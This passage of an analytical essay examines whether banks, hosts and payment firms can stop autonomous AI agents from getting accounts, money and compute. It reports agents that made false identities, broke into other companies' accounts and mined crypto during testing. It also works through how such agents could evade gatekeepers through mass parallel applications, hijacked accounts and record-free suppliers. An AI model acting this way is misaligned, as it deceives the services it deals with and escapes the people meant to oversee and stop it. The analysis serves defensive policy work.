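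The terms also bind only agents that identify themselves. Faulkner says the banks his company works with can't reliably tell a customer from an agent acting for that customer. Even when a bank knows an agent made a purchase, it may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). An opinion article in American Banker suggests that money-laundering and sanctions rules might require banks to link every agent to a verified customer. If so, many banks couldn't yet comply.

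### What agents have done without permission

Several agents have already obtained services that nobody meant them to have. The best-documented case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with internet access and with some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations without authorisation, 19 times in all. One agent created several false identities on outside services to win approval for malicious code, but a human reviewer refused it. The agent also left instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

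AISI warns that the test conditions partly caused this behaviour, and that it is unclear how far the agents understood that their targets were real. But for gatekeeping, whether an agent gets the accounts matters more than what it believes. The outside services accepted the false identities, and the episode ended because AISI noticed unusual traffic and stopped the machines.

The same month, an OpenAI agent being tested broke into the AI company Hugging Face and a customer's account at Modal Labs, a cloud computing firm. The OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) says that Modal's core platform was not breached. Hunton's *“Rogue” AI Agents*, a law firm's note on what appears to be the same incident, treats this detail as especially instructive. A host that checks every new customer perfectly can still serve an agent that has taken over an existing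 customer's account. Earlier in the year, Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that an agent had tried to mine cryptocurrency while a team affiliated with Alibaba was training it. Internal alarms exposed the attempt.

All these agents had a principal, usually a laboratory that owned the computers. None is known to have supported itself. Researchers have been testing for that ability since 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested four simple agents on 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to new obstacles. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the third quarter of 2025, AISI found that the five best models were better at the early steps of obtaining computing power and money than at copying themselves onto the computers and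 keeping access to them. The tests were simplified, and the models of late 2026 are much more capable.

Agents have also become better at paid work, so their lack of skill now protects gatekeepers much less than it did. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cited a success rate of 2.5%, now out of date, on the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test that gives agents real freelance projects and compares the results with a professional's. The index doesn't test whether an agent can find clients or persuade them to pay someone they can't identify, so a good result doesn't show that the agent could make a profit.

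The agent's margins could still be thin. *Self-Sovereign Agent* mentions an agent that earned about $200 in a week from blog posts, and a model that costs about $1 an hour to run. An agent with that income and that cost would spend $168 a week and keep $32. It could afford the extra $10 or so a month that MaxiDed's customers paid for a permissive server. If it kept running but could collect payments only two thirds of the time, its weekly income would fall to $133, which wouldn't cover the cost of the model. If the model cost ten cents an hour, the agent could break even by collecting payments only about a twelfth of the time. Interruptions can therefore bankrupt a business with thin margins, but they become less effective as models get cheaper to run.

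### The agent's advantages and handicaps

An agent's clearest advantage is that it can approach many providers with less money and effort. A person applying to fifty banks has to fill in a form for each and will probably get discouraged. An agent can send the applications in parallel, word each one differently and try again the next day. The earlier calculations showed that when an approach costs cents instead of tens of dollars, the search stays worthwhile at far higher refusal rates. Copies of an agent can also share what they learn, so once one finds a host that asks no questions, the others can go straight there, as the later agents did with the accounts in AISI's test.

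Gatekeepers can make it somewhat harder again for agents to open accounts. Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* explains that an agent's computer must solve a small puzzle before it gets a temporary account, and that Cloudflare limits how quickly anyone can create them. The puzzle is only a minor obstacle to software. Requiring applicants to appear in person is a serious one, because an agent has to recruit a human to go, whereas a human applicant only loses an afternoon. Banks know how to require this, but it would also exclude many honest customers who live far from a branch.

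An agent may also need very little. A program that rents one small server and sells translations would hardly stand out among a host's customers, and its payments would not interest a correspondent bank.

An AI agent without a principal can't sign an enforceable contract, so it has to pay in advance and, unlike a person, can't sue or threaten to sue a host that supplies nothing. The host can also usually copy whatever is on its computers, which may include the key to the agent's wallet and the agent's own program. A dishonest host could therefore take the agent's savings and keep running the agent for its own profit. Specialised hardware can help guard against this by encrypting the program while it runs, but the agent has to find a host that offers it.

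Criminals have long faced similar risks. MaxiDed's customers also paid in advance and could hardly complain to the police, yet the firm took orders for more than seven years because it mostly delivered. A host that expects repeat business from agents has a reason to be honest with them. The risk grows with an agent's wealth, and is greatest when the agent holds much more money than the host could ever earn from it in fees.

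*Self-Sovereign Agent* discusses giving such agents a limited legal personality, so that they could be sued, fined or required to post a bond. The aim is to make agents accountable, but the paper warns that full personality could shield the people who deploy them. An entity that courts can bind to a contract can usually enforce one too, so the reform might also weaken gatekeeping by removing a handicap that now makes permissive counterparties risky for agents to deal with.

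An agent also has no patron, whereas A7 had the Russian state. A government or gang could shelter an agent, but then the agent would have a principal that authorities could sanction or prosecute. An agent without a patron is more likely to pay to use a channel that others have built, as the US Treasury says ransomware gangs did with A7.

Gatekeepers can use AI too. Where a bank's junior staff follow a script, the bank could use a model to read the whole application, compare the stated trade with the payments, and draft the follow-up question that the template omits, for a few cents. This would help negligent firms most, but it would do nothing about a host that is permissive on purpose. An agent could also use the same technology to prepare a more convincing file. If many banks bought one vendor's model, one bank's refusal would predict the others' much better than it does now, but the banks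 would also be more likely to make the same mistakes. Faulkner warns that banks could both block honest customers' agents and approve hostile ones.

### Competition for agents' business

Cloudflare dropped the sign-up step because a background agent that meets a login page gets stuck and "may choose to deploy elsewhere", as Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque write in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*. Every firm that sells to software has the same worry, because an agent can compare dozens of suppliers in a minute and has no loyalty to any of them. A supplier that asks too many questions may lose the sale without learning why.

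This kind of competition reduces the number of steps, which were part of what made searching difficult. The firms want the principals' money, since an agent with no principal is hardly worth competing for. But a service that asks no questions can't tell whether an agent has a principal. In *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, Papper describes a resulting compromise, in which a human account holder will fund and cap the wallet an agent uses. The agent may declare whose it is or stay anonymous, and each merchant will decide whether to prefer agents that identify themselves. Papper expects anonymous agents to have to do more to prove themselves.

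The wallets will hold stablecoins, which may matter more than the identity rules. The counterfeit software sellers depended on cards because their customers wouldn't pay any other way. If the buyer is an agent with a wallet, that reluctance disappears, and the card networks lose much of their power over sellers. Cloudflare had not turned on payments when it announced the wallets, so nobody knows yet how much trade will move to them.

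Other pressures push standards up. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that payment companies are racing to shape AI shopping while many consumers hesitate to let agents spend their money. A firm can win hesitant customers by promising them more control. Merchants with too many disputed payments risk losing their processors, so they have reason to want a record of what the user authorised. If the shared know-your-agent protocol becomes a condition of taking cards, individual banks won't be able to undercut it openly.

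Standards will probably fall furthest among the suppliers that lose least from a mistake, namely those selling hosting, data and the use of models, all of which an agent can pay for in advance. Banks and card networks have more to lose, so they will probably stay stricter. This might be tolerable, since one strict tier can protect against lax ones elsewhere, as long as agents still need the strict tier.

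### Preventing a foothold

How much coverage gatekeepers need depends on what they are trying to achieve. The most ambitious goal is to keep an agent from getting even one server or account, which fails if one copy of the agent succeeds once. Keeping the chance of any success below 5% over a thousand approaches takes a refusal rate of about 99.995%, and no measured tier comes near that. Even if every company agent that did not reply was applying the rule, coverage in the first shell-company experiment was about 91%. Hundreds of American employers hired North Koreans despite a complete legal ban on doing so.

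Those figures are for customers who applied in the ordinary way. The break-in at Modal's customer shows that an agent can also get service without applying, and Conway Cloud and Cloudflare's temporary accounts required no name. Preventing an agent from gaining a foothold looks feasible only when it needs something that a handful of suppliers control, such as a large cluster of advanced chips, and a small agent doesn't need one.

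### Preventing growth

A less ambitious goal is to keep an agent that has got in from becoming a large operation. *Self-Sovereign Agent* gives the condition for a family of copies to persist while its opponents shut down individual members:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}},$$

where the left side is the rate at which new copies start and the right side the rate at which existing ones disappear. Suppose that each copy lasts 30 days on average and sets up another every 15 days, at the 8.7% acceptance rate from the shell-company experiment. The number of copies then doubles about every three weeks. If gatekeepers halve the acceptance rate, each copy needs 30 days to replace itself and growth stops. Coverage of roughly 95.7% is then enough, compared with 99.995% for preventing a foothold. Closing accounts after 15 days instead of 30 would have the same effect without any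 stricter checks at the start.

This result is fragile because it assumes a fixed number of approaches per day. An agent that makes ten times as many would double the number of copies in about a day at the original acceptance rate, and gatekeepers would have to refuse about 99.6% of approaches to stop it. Easy parallel searching therefore undermines this goal more than any other advantage the agent has. Limiting how fast one customer can apply is the natural defence, but it works only if the firm can recognise when many applicants are the same customer.

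The historical evidence is fairly encouraging. The counterfeit software sellers, Kiwi Farms and Danske's Estonian branch all kept finding suppliers for a time after others had refused them, but they did much less business or closed. (Danske was also closing accounts by then.) The exception is A7, which had state backing.

An agent's growth also depends on demand. If a hundred copies sell translations, they compete with one another, and each new copy has to earn enough to pay for its computing power. But a copy that runs on stolen computing power doesn't have to pay for it, so only the takedown rate matters for its growth.

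### Keeping activity traceable

Gatekeepers could instead let agents in and make sure that somebody can follow what they do. This requires records, so a firm that accepts every agent and keeps good logs would help, even though it would do nothing to prevent agents from gaining a foothold. Stricter gatekeeping can make activity harder to follow, as it did when remittance companies turned to cash and pill sellers began using false merchant codes.

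The more firms an agent approaches, the more likely it is to find one that accepts it, but the harder it is to leave no trace. If it deals with five firms and each has a 50% chance of keeping a usable record, there is a 97% chance that at least one record will exist. An agent that knows which firms keep no records could deal only with those, but it would have to do so in every tier and every month, and a single strict counterparty might be enough to expose it.

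A record's usefulness depends on what it leads to. If an agent has a principal, the record leads to a person; otherwise it leads to a machine, which a cooperative host can switch off, or to a wallet. Anyone can see a wallet's payments on a public blockchain, but freezing the money usually requires the cooperation of whoever issued the coin or will exchange it for dollars.

A proposal in Fortune (2026) describes a better trail. The user signs an authorisation, and every firm that handles the task records the same reference number, the rule it applied and its decision. If the agent passes work to another agent, the reference and the original limits go with it. The records must be tamper-evident, and the reference should be short-lived and visible only to firms involved in the task, because a permanent one would let companies track people across services. This protects honest users, but it also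 makes it harder to link an agent's activities that are months apart.

In the best measured comparison, reports from foreign banks cut Denmark's offshore tax gap by about 70% although the United States took no part, so traceability can achieve a lot even when a large jurisdiction is missing. But those reports frightened people who had tax to pay and a reputation to lose. An agent without a principal has no such fears, so reports about it would have to reach somebody who acts on them.

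### Buying time, and needing little of it

Even if some firm will always accept the agent, defenders of partial gatekeeping can argue that slow, costly access gives its opponents more time to respond. An agent that needs two weeks to replace each account grows slowly, and its opponents can learn to recognize it in the meantime. *Self-Sovereign Agent* concedes part of this argument, saying that central control affects how common such agents are but can't prevent them from existing. It adds that even rare ones could do disproportionate harm, as early computer viruses did.

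Extra time helps only if someone acts during it. AISI shut down its test within about an hour of the alert, because it controlled the machines and its staff were watching the traffic. Even so, the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. Danske received warnings for years before it closed its non-resident business.

The other side's best reply is that a capable agent may need access only briefly. Switching costs and interruptions hurt a customer who has to stay in business, but they matter little to an agent that only needs to use a server for an afternoon, make a single payment or copy itself elsewhere. If the host closes the account the next morning, the agent has already done what it needed to do.

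Defenders can answer that brief access usually comes with low limits. Cloudflare's temporary accounts allow one database of up to 100 megabytes, and its arrangement with Stripe starts with a cap of $100 a month. Banks can also keep new customers' limits low, so that a customer has to behave well for months before it can do much damage. But a hundred new accounts would have a much higher combined limit, and Papper points out that one person can already run dozens of agents. The limits therefore have to apply to whoever controls the accounts, which again requires identifying them.

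Low starting limits also don't help when an agent takes over an account that someone else has built up over years, because the agent gets the owner's spending limit and good record. The owner is the person most likely to notice, but may not look at the account until the next bill arrives.
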